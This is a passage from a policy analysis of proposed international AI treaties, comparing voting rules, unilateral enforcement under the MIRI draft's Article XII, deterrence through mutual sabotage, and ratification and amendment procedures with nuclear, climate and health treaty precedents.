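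Britain, France and Germany started the process of ending Iran's sanctions relief on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China tried to extend the relief for six months, and the United Nations' *UN / Iran Sanctions Vote* records that they again won only four votes. Rudaw lists six earlier resolutions against Iran that came back into force.

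Opponents disputed the snapback's legality. Russia told the Council that it had no legal or procedural grounds. Its ambassador said that the three European states had "grossly violated" the deal's own procedure for settling disputes, Iran International reported. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran had seriously failed to meet its commitments. In October, Iran, Russia and China told the UN in a joint letter that they considered the European move legally flawed.

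Britain's reading fits the text of the trigger better, since the resolution makes the return of sanctions depend on the notification and the failed vote. But even a simple trigger can be unclear. In August 2020, the United States tried to start the same process after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members opposed this, mostly because they no longer regarded the United States as a participant, and the sanctions did not return. An AI agreement would have to state who may trigger a reverse vote, whether a state that has itself broken the agreement may do so, and who settles disputes over these questions.

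An automatic measure may also have political drawbacks. The three European governments offered to delay the snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, cooperated with nuclear inspectors and dealt with its enriched uranium, but they could not reach a deal. Iran responded by moving to suspend an agreement with the inspectors, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* indicates. The rule prevented two powerful states from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions or keep Iran cooperating.

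Thirty days is much too long to wait to stop a training run, so the design would suit a penalty better. For example, a state accused of hiding a data centre could lose its right to import AI chips after a week unless the other members voted to preserve that right. The accused state would then have a reason to produce evidence quickly, whereas under a consensus rule it gains by waiting.

### What unanimity protects

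Despite these failures, the most important states may refuse to join an agreement that gives them no veto. Scher and colleagues expect that the permanent members of the Security Council and other major powers will join only if it serves their security and economic interests. The United States is unlikely to accept limits that China and a group of smaller states could tighten without US consent. If either country stayed out, the limits would restrain much less of the world's frontier training, however good the voting rules were.

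Broad consent also helps rules spread. CSIS notes that Wassenaar includes India and Turkey, and that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members. A list drawn up by a few American allies might have looked like a tool against China, and fewer countries might have copied it. Governments also find it harder to call a measure illegal, as Russia and China did with the sanctions on Iran, when they have agreed to it.

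A veto makes agreement less likely, but for the same reason it also protects against mistakes. If two governments would each support an unjustified measure one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, both would do so only one time in 25. This protection is valuable when a false alarm could shut down data centres that serve millions of people.

A consensus rule is especially valuable when the proposal is to loosen a limit. A company may lobby for an exception, or a government may want a higher threshold before an election, and one cautious member can block the change. The existing limit then remains, which is relatively safe. But the same rule lets one member block the inspection of a suspected data centre, in which case the suspected training continues.

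### Different rules for tightening and loosening

An agreement could make it easy to tighten a limit temporarily and hard to loosen one. In a two-member council, either government might be able to order a short pause or lower a threshold, but both would have to agree to raise it. A larger council could let a third of its members impose a temporary restriction and require a majority to remove it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers some precedent for treating tightening and loosening differently, since it allows a qualified majority to tighten certain controls for every party.

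In the MIRI draft, once the Director-General's 30-day power has expired, the same veto applies whether a member wants to lower a threshold or raise it.

If one government can always tighten the limits but both must agree to loosen them, the limits will tend toward whatever the stricter government prefers. That government may have motives other than safety. The draft would let existing models stay in use, so a state with better models could preserve its lead by making new training harder for everyone. Its rival might then leave the agreement. An expiry date and a requirement for new evidence would reduce this danger, as they would for the Director-General's power, and a yearly quota on restrictions would make governments save them for serious cases.

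Some changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening a limit. For example, the technical body might propose a new way of counting FLOP that makes one kind of training look larger and another smaller, so that an American company gains while a Chinese one loses. The agreement could require consensus for any change that loosens the limit for someone, but then opponents could block a useful correction by pointing to one developer who would benefit. Voting separately on each part would help where the parts can stand alone.

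A fixed limit also loosens about threefold each year, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. If a council cannot agree to lower the limit, it in practice allows more capable models, even though no member voted to allow them.

The agreement could use a reverse rule, under which the threshold would fall on a schedule set in advance unless the Council agreed to stop it. For example, it could fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Neither government could then weaken the limit by refusing to vote. The schedule might prove too strict, because the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods, which could slow progress. The governments could instead tie each reduction to measured progress, but they would have to agree beforehand on who would measure it. Otherwise, either government could block a reduction by refusing to agree on that choice.

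## When states act alone

If the Executive Council is deadlocked or too slow, Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any member act alone against a dangerous AI project. The permitted measures range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes, and the target may be another member or a state that never joined. International law lets governments refuse trade and visas. On the usual reading, though, it forbids bombing a foreign data centre unless the UN Security Council has approved it or an armed attack is under way or about to begin. A treaty cannot take that protection away from a state that hasn't joined it.

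### What Article XII permits

The draft calls these measures Protective Actions. A member may take one if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Superintelligence here means AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorization, Article II presumes that aim, and the member doesn't have to prove it. A company that trained a translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without authorization, using half the compute Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, would be presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence.

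The draft doesn't define credible evidence or require the member to show it to anyone before acting. The Council may recommend a Protective Action, but a member can take one without a recommendation.

Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover most prohibited training, because a large run can pass the limit within days or weeks. Sanctions often take years to change a government's behaviour. The milder steps would be most useful against a state that is still building its data centre.

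If they fail, a member may sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips, or disable or destroy AI hardware by military means. The member must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and it may not use the action to take territory or resources or to change a government. It must also publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The member can delay the statement until security permits, so covert sabotage might stay secret for a long time.

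The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the acting state decides the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The Council then reviews the action. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the acting state, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. The draft does not mention compensation for the victim of a mistaken strike.

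Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself or an ally. Excluding the acting state from the vote would not help much, because the Council has only two members. China alone would judge a US strike on a data centre in a third country, and it would not be neutral about a strike on one in China. A panel of judges from other countries would be more credible.

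### Self-defence and the strikes on Iran

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which examines sabotage of a rival's AI, lists three exceptions: consent by the affected state, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues base their Article XII on this right and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

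Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. On the strictest reading, the attack must already have started. Others think an older customary right to strike first against an imminent attack survived the Charter. Judge Stephen Schwebel argued this in a 1986 dissent at the International Court of Justice, quoted in Karnavas's *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*. The classic test, from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Few lawyers accept a right to remove a danger that might only materialize years later.

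The draft cites the strikes of June 2025 as a precedent. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Both governments wrote to the UN to claim self-defence, pointing to Iran's nuclear ambitions and the armed groups it supports. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that critics thought the American letter made a weak case that an attack was imminent and that Iran controlled those groups.

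Legal scholars disagreed. Marko Milanovic wrote within hours that Israel's operation was almost certainly illegal, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. A group of international law scholars made the same charge against both countries in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog. But the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel responded lawfully to an imminent attack. It also mentions the view that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, in which case Israel needed no new justification.

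Governments also disagreed about the strikes. France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence, while Russia and China called the strikes violations of international law, according to Rise to Peace's *Prevention or Provocation?* (2025). China's position is awkward for the MIRI draft, which relies on the strikes as a precedent and names China as one of the agreement's two founding powers. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor.

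Even the more permissive view of self-defence doesn't fit Article XII well, because it requires an imminent armed attack, and the draft's test is whether a dangerous AI project is imminent. A company that trains an oversized model is not attacking anyone, and MIRI's main fear is a disaster that the developer does not intend. The legal defence of necessity is closer to this situation, since it can excuse a state for breaking an obligation in order to escape a grave and imminent peril. Necessity might excuse breaking a trade treaty, but it cannot excuse aggression.

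A strike would also be subject to the law of war, whatever the agreement called it. Just Security concludes that Iran's later attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain "undeniably" began an armed conflict with those countries. The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives and forbids those likely to cause excessive civilian harm. A commercial data centre that trains a civilian model may not be a military objective. The draft's promise to limit harm where practical is therefore weaker than the rules that already apply.

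The strikes on Iran also made verification harder. By September 2025, international inspectors had lost access and could not account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, Opinio Juris reports. The bombing of Iraq in December 1998, another of the draft's precedents, had a similar result. Weapons inspectors left just before it began and did not return for almost four years. In an AI case, inspectors might be the only people able to find out whether someone had copied a model's weights before a strike.

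### Countermeasures and states that never joined

States have more freedom when they don't use force. A government may refuse visas or stop selling chips without special justification, unless it has promised otherwise. It may sometimes go further and break an obligation to a state that has broken one first, which lawyers call a countermeasure. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, must not involve force, and must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The acting state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

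Cutting off a developer's access to rented chips is easy to reverse, unlike destroying the chips. Lawyers generally treat a cyber operation that physically wrecks equipment as a use of force, but they disagree about one that only corrupts data.

| Measure | Against a member that breaks the limits | Against a state that never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans, refusal to sell chips | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
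| Freezing government assets | Possible as a countermeasure | Hard to justify without the Security Council |
| Corrupting data in a training run | Disputed | Disputed, with a weaker justification |
| Destroying a data centre | Needs self-defence, the Security Council or valid consent | Needs self-defence, the Security Council or valid consent |

The columns differ because a state that never joined has not promised to limit AI training. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind such a state without its consent. Article XII covers non-members that act "in violation of" the agreement, although they cannot violate an agreement they never accepted. The promise not to retaliate does not bind them either. If a member illegally bombed a data centre in a non-member, the victim could defend itself and ask its allies for help.

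The Security Council could close this gap, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member. In 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI training could require states outside the agreement to respect the limits and authorize force if they refused. It would need the support or abstention of Russia, Britain and France as well as the United States and China. The draft mentions going to the Security Council as one of several steps to try before force, but a resolution passed when the agreement begins would be more useful.

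Members are in a different position because they signed Article XII and so arguably consented to strikes in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent is valid when the government objects at the time. If it is not, Article XII may conflict with the ban on aggression, a peremptory rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void, and a court cannot strike out the offending article and keep the rest, so the training limits could be void as well. A court would probably avoid this result by reading Article XII as permitting only what the Charter already permits, but then the article would give members no new right to use force.

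### The case for an open threat

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They state it because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think a government is less likely to start a prohibited project if it knows how others will respond. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) likewise compares the agreement to a military alliance in which former rivals unite against an urgent common threat.

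Scher and colleagues also argue that written rules make misuse easier to prevent. Their argument is persuasive because states sabotage each other's weapons programmes even without a treaty. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and they published neither a justification nor a condition for stopping. But an agreement could require a public statement, a narrow target and an independent review without claiming to authorize force. It could state that the legality of force depends only on the UN Charter.

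False alarms are a serious danger even if every government acts in good faith. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 1,000 suspicious buildings, of which five contain prohibited training. If their methods detect 90% of the real cases and wrongly flag 2% of the others, they will flag about 24 buildings, and only four or five of those will contain prohibited training. Officials would look for more evidence before a strike, but in an emergency they might have only hours. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government linked to nerve gas. The government claimed self-defence but never published conclusive evidence.

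Article XII's threat of force is also least credible against the countries that hold most of the chips. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and China might be unable to tell a limited strike from the beginning of a larger attack. China's promise not to retaliate would therefore give little assurance. The threat would be more credible against a small country with few chips, but such a country would be less likely to build a superintelligence.

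A state may also use its right to act alone as a pretext. In 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus. Their treaty allowed each of them to act alone if joint action proved impossible, with the "sole aim" of restoring the arrangements it had created. Turkey invoked this clause when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and its troops are still in the north of the island. Article XII's ban on permanent occupation might be no easier to enforce than that limit. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warns that China, Russia and India can later use any precedent that the United States sets.

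### Deterrence without a treaty

Other strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of common procedures. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. According to Delaney's summary of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival built superintelligence alone, so they would use force to prevent this. Each government would expect this response and restrain its own projects.

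Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, doesn't depend on a treaty or a council's agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's AI development and could sabotage it.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that either condition would hold. Hendrycks has suggested that states should act when AI research becomes fully automated, and expects the process to take months and be visible to rivals. MIRI replies that the process might move too fast for states to respond, and that companies automate research gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. Foreign governments would also struggle to judge a model's abilities from outside. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using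 the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but that threat is hard to make credible if nobody can tell when to carry it out.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. A developer can restart training from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In simulated AI races, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects and kept building their own. If sabotage cannot stop a project, a government has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

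Some critics, including Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also think states may lack the foresight to recognize the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* disagrees, arguing that national security officials will understand the stakes and that a project that might escape control would alarm even the allies of the country running it. Evidence is thin, but in April 2025 MIRI observed that, apart from export controls, states did not yet seem to be threatening or sabotaging each other's AI progress.

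MIRI instead proposes acting earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or gathers many of them in one place. Its draft does this by limiting chip clusters. A data centre under construction is much easier to see than a model's abilities, and its construction leaves time for sanctions and negotiation. MIRI acknowledges that governments with their own chips may still abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt they can stop a rival. Acting earlier also means threatening force over a data centre where nobody has yet trained a model, and whose owner may only want to run permitted ones.

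## Ratification, entry into force and amendment

A treaty may take effect a month after it opens for signature, or it may never take effect. Amending it can be just as slow if every member must approve. Both delays weaken a cap on computing power. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap left unchanged for *t* years loosens by a factor of 3^*t*, or about 1.7 after six months.

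Developers could also use the wait to train models that the treaty would ban. Nuclear powers did something similar while diplomats were negotiating the nuclear test ban. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China carried out its last in July 1996. The MIRI draft would let existing models stay in use, so a company would have a strong reason to finish a large training run before the limit applied. It is unclear whether a signatory's duty not to undermine the treaty would oblige it to stop such a run. Negotiators could remove the incentive by setting a cutoff date earlier than the text's publication and banning the use of any model trained above the limit after that date.

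### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database lists ten signatories on the first day, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. Eleven more had signed by October 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but no other ratification is publicly known as of December 2026, so the convention is still not in force.

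The convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. If the last one arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, the first day of the month after the three-month waiting period ends.

The three required ratifications must come from the 19 of the 46 members that are outside the EU. None of the 27 EU countries has signed, and the draft of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) explains that the convention overlaps so much with the EU AI Act that only the Union has the power to join. The Union's single ratification doesn't count toward the three. Of the 19 members outside the EU, 15 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, as well as very small states such as Andorra and San Marino.

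EU member states might still join later. The Union wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention. If it does not get them, the draft decision calls for the European Commission to propose letting the member states join too. But the Conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention has entered into force, so the member states would join too late to count toward the first five ratifications.

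Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, suggests two reasons why ratification has been slow. It may require a parliamentary vote, talks between ministries and new domestic laws. Governments may also be wary of the Conference, which could gradually develop common expectations of how members should regulate AI. The article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting AI regulation when they sign, and ratifying would add duties without much more credit. This explanation is plausible, though two years is not unusually long for a treaty of this kind.

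The convention would also be slow to change. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, which takes effect 30 days after every party has accepted it. One parliament that never votes can therefore hold up all the others. The convention partly avoids this problem by setting broad principles with no technical limits that could go out of date. The Conference can also recommend how members should interpret the text, which takes no ratification but doesn't bind them. A compute cap could not rely on broad principles because it has to specify a number.

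China cannot join the convention yet. It took no part in the negotiations, so it would need an invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree to invite it.

### Domestic approval in the United States, the EU and China

A treaty needs two-thirds of the vote in the US Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so a president usually has to win over many members of the other party. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, eight and a half months after it was signed. It rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it.

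The president can avoid the two-thirds vote with an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally in the same way. Some rest on the president's own constitutional powers, while Congress approves others by an ordinary majority in both houses. Richard Nixon used the second method for a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers. It entered into force 130 days after he signed it.

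A US executive agreement on AI might face two legal problems. A US statute forbids the government to limit armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, and lawyers would argue over whether this covers military data centres. The president also can't create new criminal offences through an agreement with a foreign leader. Existing export-control law covers chips that leave the country, but a ban on large training runs inside the United States would probably need new legislation. The agreement could therefore bind the United States under international law before the government had the power to enforce it domestically.

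In the EU, the Council, which represents the member governments, decides whether to sign and ratify. For many important agreements it first needs the European Parliament's consent. The AI convention took the EU just over 20 months from signature to ratification:

| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs | |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commission's proposal to ratify reaches the Council | 9 months |
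| 28 July 2025 | The Council decides to ask for Parliament's consent | 8 weeks |
| 11 March 2026 | Parliament consents | 7 months |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies | 9 weeks |

No crisis was driving this process, and the convention required little new European law. The EU can move much faster. In 2016 it approved the Paris climate agreement within days once governments saw a chance to bring it into force that year.

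A treaty that limited training could be harder for the EU to approve than the AI convention. The Council of the EU notes that national security remains each member state's responsibility. If the limits covered military AI, both the Union and all 27 member states would probably have to ratify the treaty. The EU's trade agreement with Canada also needed every member state's approval, and several national parliaments still hadn't given it nine years after the 2016 signing.

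In China, the State Council (the cabinet) negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee usually meets about every two months and can hold extra sessions. It is very unlikely to reject a treaty that the Communist Party's leaders support, so most of the delay comes before the vote, while those leaders decide. For an agreement between the United States and China, approval by the US Senate would probably take the longest.

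### Why some treaties start sooner than others

The clause on entry into force can affect when an agreement takes effect as much as how quickly any parliament ratifies it. The last column of the table shows how much a fixed compute cap would loosen over the same period if efficiency tripled each year.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Time taken | Requirement | Cap loosens by |
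|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 31 days | Consent of 3 states, then 30 days | 1.1 times |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 | 196 days | 55 parties with 55% of emissions, then 30 days | 1.8 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 months | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | 6.3 times |
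| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 years so far | All of 44 named states, then 180 days | |

The Early Notification Convention, which requires states to warn each other of nuclear accidents, entered into force quickly because only three states had to consent to be bound. A state could also consent by signature alone, without ratifying. Political conditions were unusually favorable, since Chernobyl had happened five months before the convention opened for signature and the duties it created were light. Negotiators could also work from guidelines on the same subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in January 1985. Experts met in Vienna in July 1986 and finished the text in under four weeks.

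The convention entered into force quickly partly because it required few ratifications, so it bound few states at first. The United States did not ratify it until 1988. A low threshold suits a duty to warn because each additional member is useful to the others. It suits a cap on AI training less well, because three states without large data centres could bring the cap into force with almost no effect.

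The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in it have ratified, so any one of them can block it for everyone. All 44 had nuclear reactors, and Britain, China and Russia wanted to be sure that India, Pakistan and Israel were among those bound. India announced before the treaty opened for signature that it would not sign. Eight of the 44 have never ratified, including the United States and China, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

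The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect even though it has not entered into force. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996, which has since built a worldwide network of monitoring stations and detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Most nuclear powers also stopped testing voluntarily. However, no state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. Signatories to an AI agreement could likewise start tracking chips before it enters into force, but inspectors would need some other legal basis to enter a data centre.

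The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only three states whose ratification it needed to enter into force, the three that other states most wanted to bind. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the US Senate's vote until the following March. The United States and the Soviet Union then waited for each other and deposited their ratifications on the same day. France and China did not join until 1992, so the treaty took effect without two of the five nuclear powers.

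The Paris Agreement could enter into force without ratification by any particular country. Its emissions requirement meant that some large polluters had to join, but no single country could block it. The United States and China both joined on 3 September 2016, and other governments hurried to ratify before the US presidential election in November. Barack Obama joined by executive agreement, which was possible partly because the text does not make countries' emission targets legally binding. In the final hours of negotiation, American officials had insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets. These concessions helped the agreement take effect quickly but left it with somewhat less legal force.

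The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a similar requirement of 55 parties and 55% of industrialised countries' emissions, but took almost seven years to enter into force. The United States, which produced 36% of those emissions in 1990, refused to ratify, so entry into force depended on Russia, which did not ratify until November 2004. The different result suggests that political support from the largest countries matters more than the exact percentage.

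For a training cap, it seems best to require ratification by a short list of named states. If the agreement took effect only once the United States and China had both ratified, neither would have to restrain itself before the other did. Each additional state on the list could block the agreement by not ratifying, as has happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A requirement based on computing power, such as members holding 80% of the world's AI chips, would probably have the same effect as naming the two countries, but governments would first have to agree on who owned how many chips.

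### Ways to start before ratification

States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The obligations bind them in the meantime, but a state can usually end them by announcing that it doesn't intend to join. Provisional application can work quickly, as it did in Syria. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, and under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The convention would not bind Syria for another 30 days, so Syria promised to apply it provisionally. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria.

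Provisional application can also bind a country for years without its parliament's approval. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal held that Russia was bound because it had applied the treaty provisionally, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Legislatures may therefore insist on a time limit. An AI agreement could let provisional application lapse after, say, six months unless the national legislature had voted by then.

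An executive agreement can bind both sides as soon as they sign. Washington and Moscow signed one for their hotline on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line was working by the end of August. The US–China incident channel could have the same legal basis. It would require little from either legislature, because neither government would have to restrict its companies.

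A political commitment is faster still. On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy many of them. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty, which would have taken years to negotiate. But the pledges did not provide for inspections, and the United States later doubted that Russia had kept all of its promises. In an AI emergency, the two presidents could announce within a day that they were pausing all training above a certain size, but the announcement alone would not let either check that the other had stopped.

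### Ways to change the rules without ratification

The slowest way to change a treaty is an amendment that each member must ratify. Many treaties therefore put technical details in an annex that is easier to change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to an annex is approved without a vote if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, all the members decide together. Members have 180 days to prepare before an approved change takes effect.

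This procedure is faster than ratification but can still be slow. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Novichok agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals. Members agreed to add them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would be about twelve times looser after the same delay.

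The EU AI Act has a quicker amendment procedure. The Commission can change the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold by itself to reflect better algorithms or hardware. Either Parliament or the Council can object within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. The procedure works because the member states have already given the EU power to make law for them. China and the United States are unlikely to give an international body similar power.

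The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, in force since 1989, distinguishes between adjustments and amendments. An adjustment tightens or reschedules the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. Members first try to agree by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after the UN notifies members, the adjustment binds all of them, including those that voted against it. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

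Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol can take effect much faster than amendments. In September 2007, members agreed to phase out HCFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, about ten years earlier than planned. This adjustment took effect eight months later, in May 2008. The Kigali Amendment, which extended the protocol to HFCs, the gases that often replaced HCFCs, was adopted in October 2016 and took more than 26 months to enter into force. The United States did not ratify it until 2022.

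Members of the Montreal Protocol have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how an outvoted great power would react. The possibility of a vote may still have made countries more willing to compromise. The protocol also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Scientific panels assess the ozone layer at least every four years, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. AI researchers disagree about how dangerous a model of a given size is, and AI companies have no obvious substitute for a larger model.

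The same distinction between adjustments and amendments could work for AI. Lowering a FLOP threshold would be an adjustment, because members had already accepted a threshold. Controlling something new, such as how companies run finished models, would need an amendment and ratification. Legislatures would then know roughly how far the rules could change without their consent.

American courts may still object to rules that an international body makes later. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court reasoned that treating such decisions as law would raise constitutional problems by handing lawmaking to an international body. The ruling did not strike down the protocol's adjustment procedure. Congress had largely avoided the problem for adjustments in 1990, when it directed the Environmental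 Protection Agency to speed up its own limits if the protocol's schedule became stricter. Congress could likewise pass a law directing a US agency to adopt any lower threshold that the members of an AI agreement set.

When the World Health Organization's members adopt an amendment to the International Health Regulations, it binds each state that doesn't reject it before a deadline, so almost 200 countries don't each have to ratify it. In June 2024 they adopted a package of amendments that created a new and more serious level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The WHO notified governments that September, and most had ten months to object. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after their adoption.

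The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained that the amendments gave the WHO too large a role and that the public had too little say in them. The first complaint is debatable, since the amendments do not let the WHO order a lockdown or override national law. The second is stronger, because a government that does not object can be bound without a vote in its legislature.

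An opt-out procedure works for health reporting because the remaining countries still benefit when one opts out. It would work poorly for a compute cap. If the United States rejected a lower threshold, China would have little reason to accept it, and the cap would probably stay where it was for both. The procedure would work better for changes to the content of incident reports or the list of events that governments must warn each other about.

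Each of these faster methods gives something up:

| Method | Legal force | Democratic control | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional application | Binding, but usually easy to end | Legislature has not yet approved | Only states that choose it |
| Executive agreement | Binding | Avoids the two-thirds Senate vote, and sometimes Congress altogether | Usually two or a few states |
| Political commitment | None | Leaders decide alone | Only states that volunteer |
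| Technical annex | Binding | Legislature approves the procedure, but not each change | All members |
| Montreal adjustment | Binding, even on members that vote against it | Same as for an annex, and other states can outvote a government | All members |
| Health regulations | Binding on states that do not object | Silence counts as consent | States that reject the change stay outside it |

### How the AI drafts would begin and change

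Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Any two states would be enough, even Iceland and Uruguay. Later members would be bound 30 days after they ratified. The low threshold would let the treaty start quickly, but its ban covers possession as well as development, so the first two members would have to give up systems that other states could keep using. A government with a large AI industry would probably wait for its rivals to ratify first.

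The treaty is also vague about how to change its thresholds. Miotti expects both to fall as algorithms improve, but the text has no voting rule for the yearly review. A future agency would adjust the thresholds, and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Until members agreed to create that agency, a government could argue that any new threshold was an amendment that would bind it only with its consent.

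None of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles is devoted to ratification or entry into force. The Vienna Convention's default rule would then apply, and the agreement would start when all the states that negotiated it had consented. This would work well if only the United States and China negotiated the agreement, but if 40 governments took part, any one of them could delay it indefinitely, as with the test ban. Negotiators could prevent this by adding a sentence that makes the agreement start when the two Council members have ratified it.

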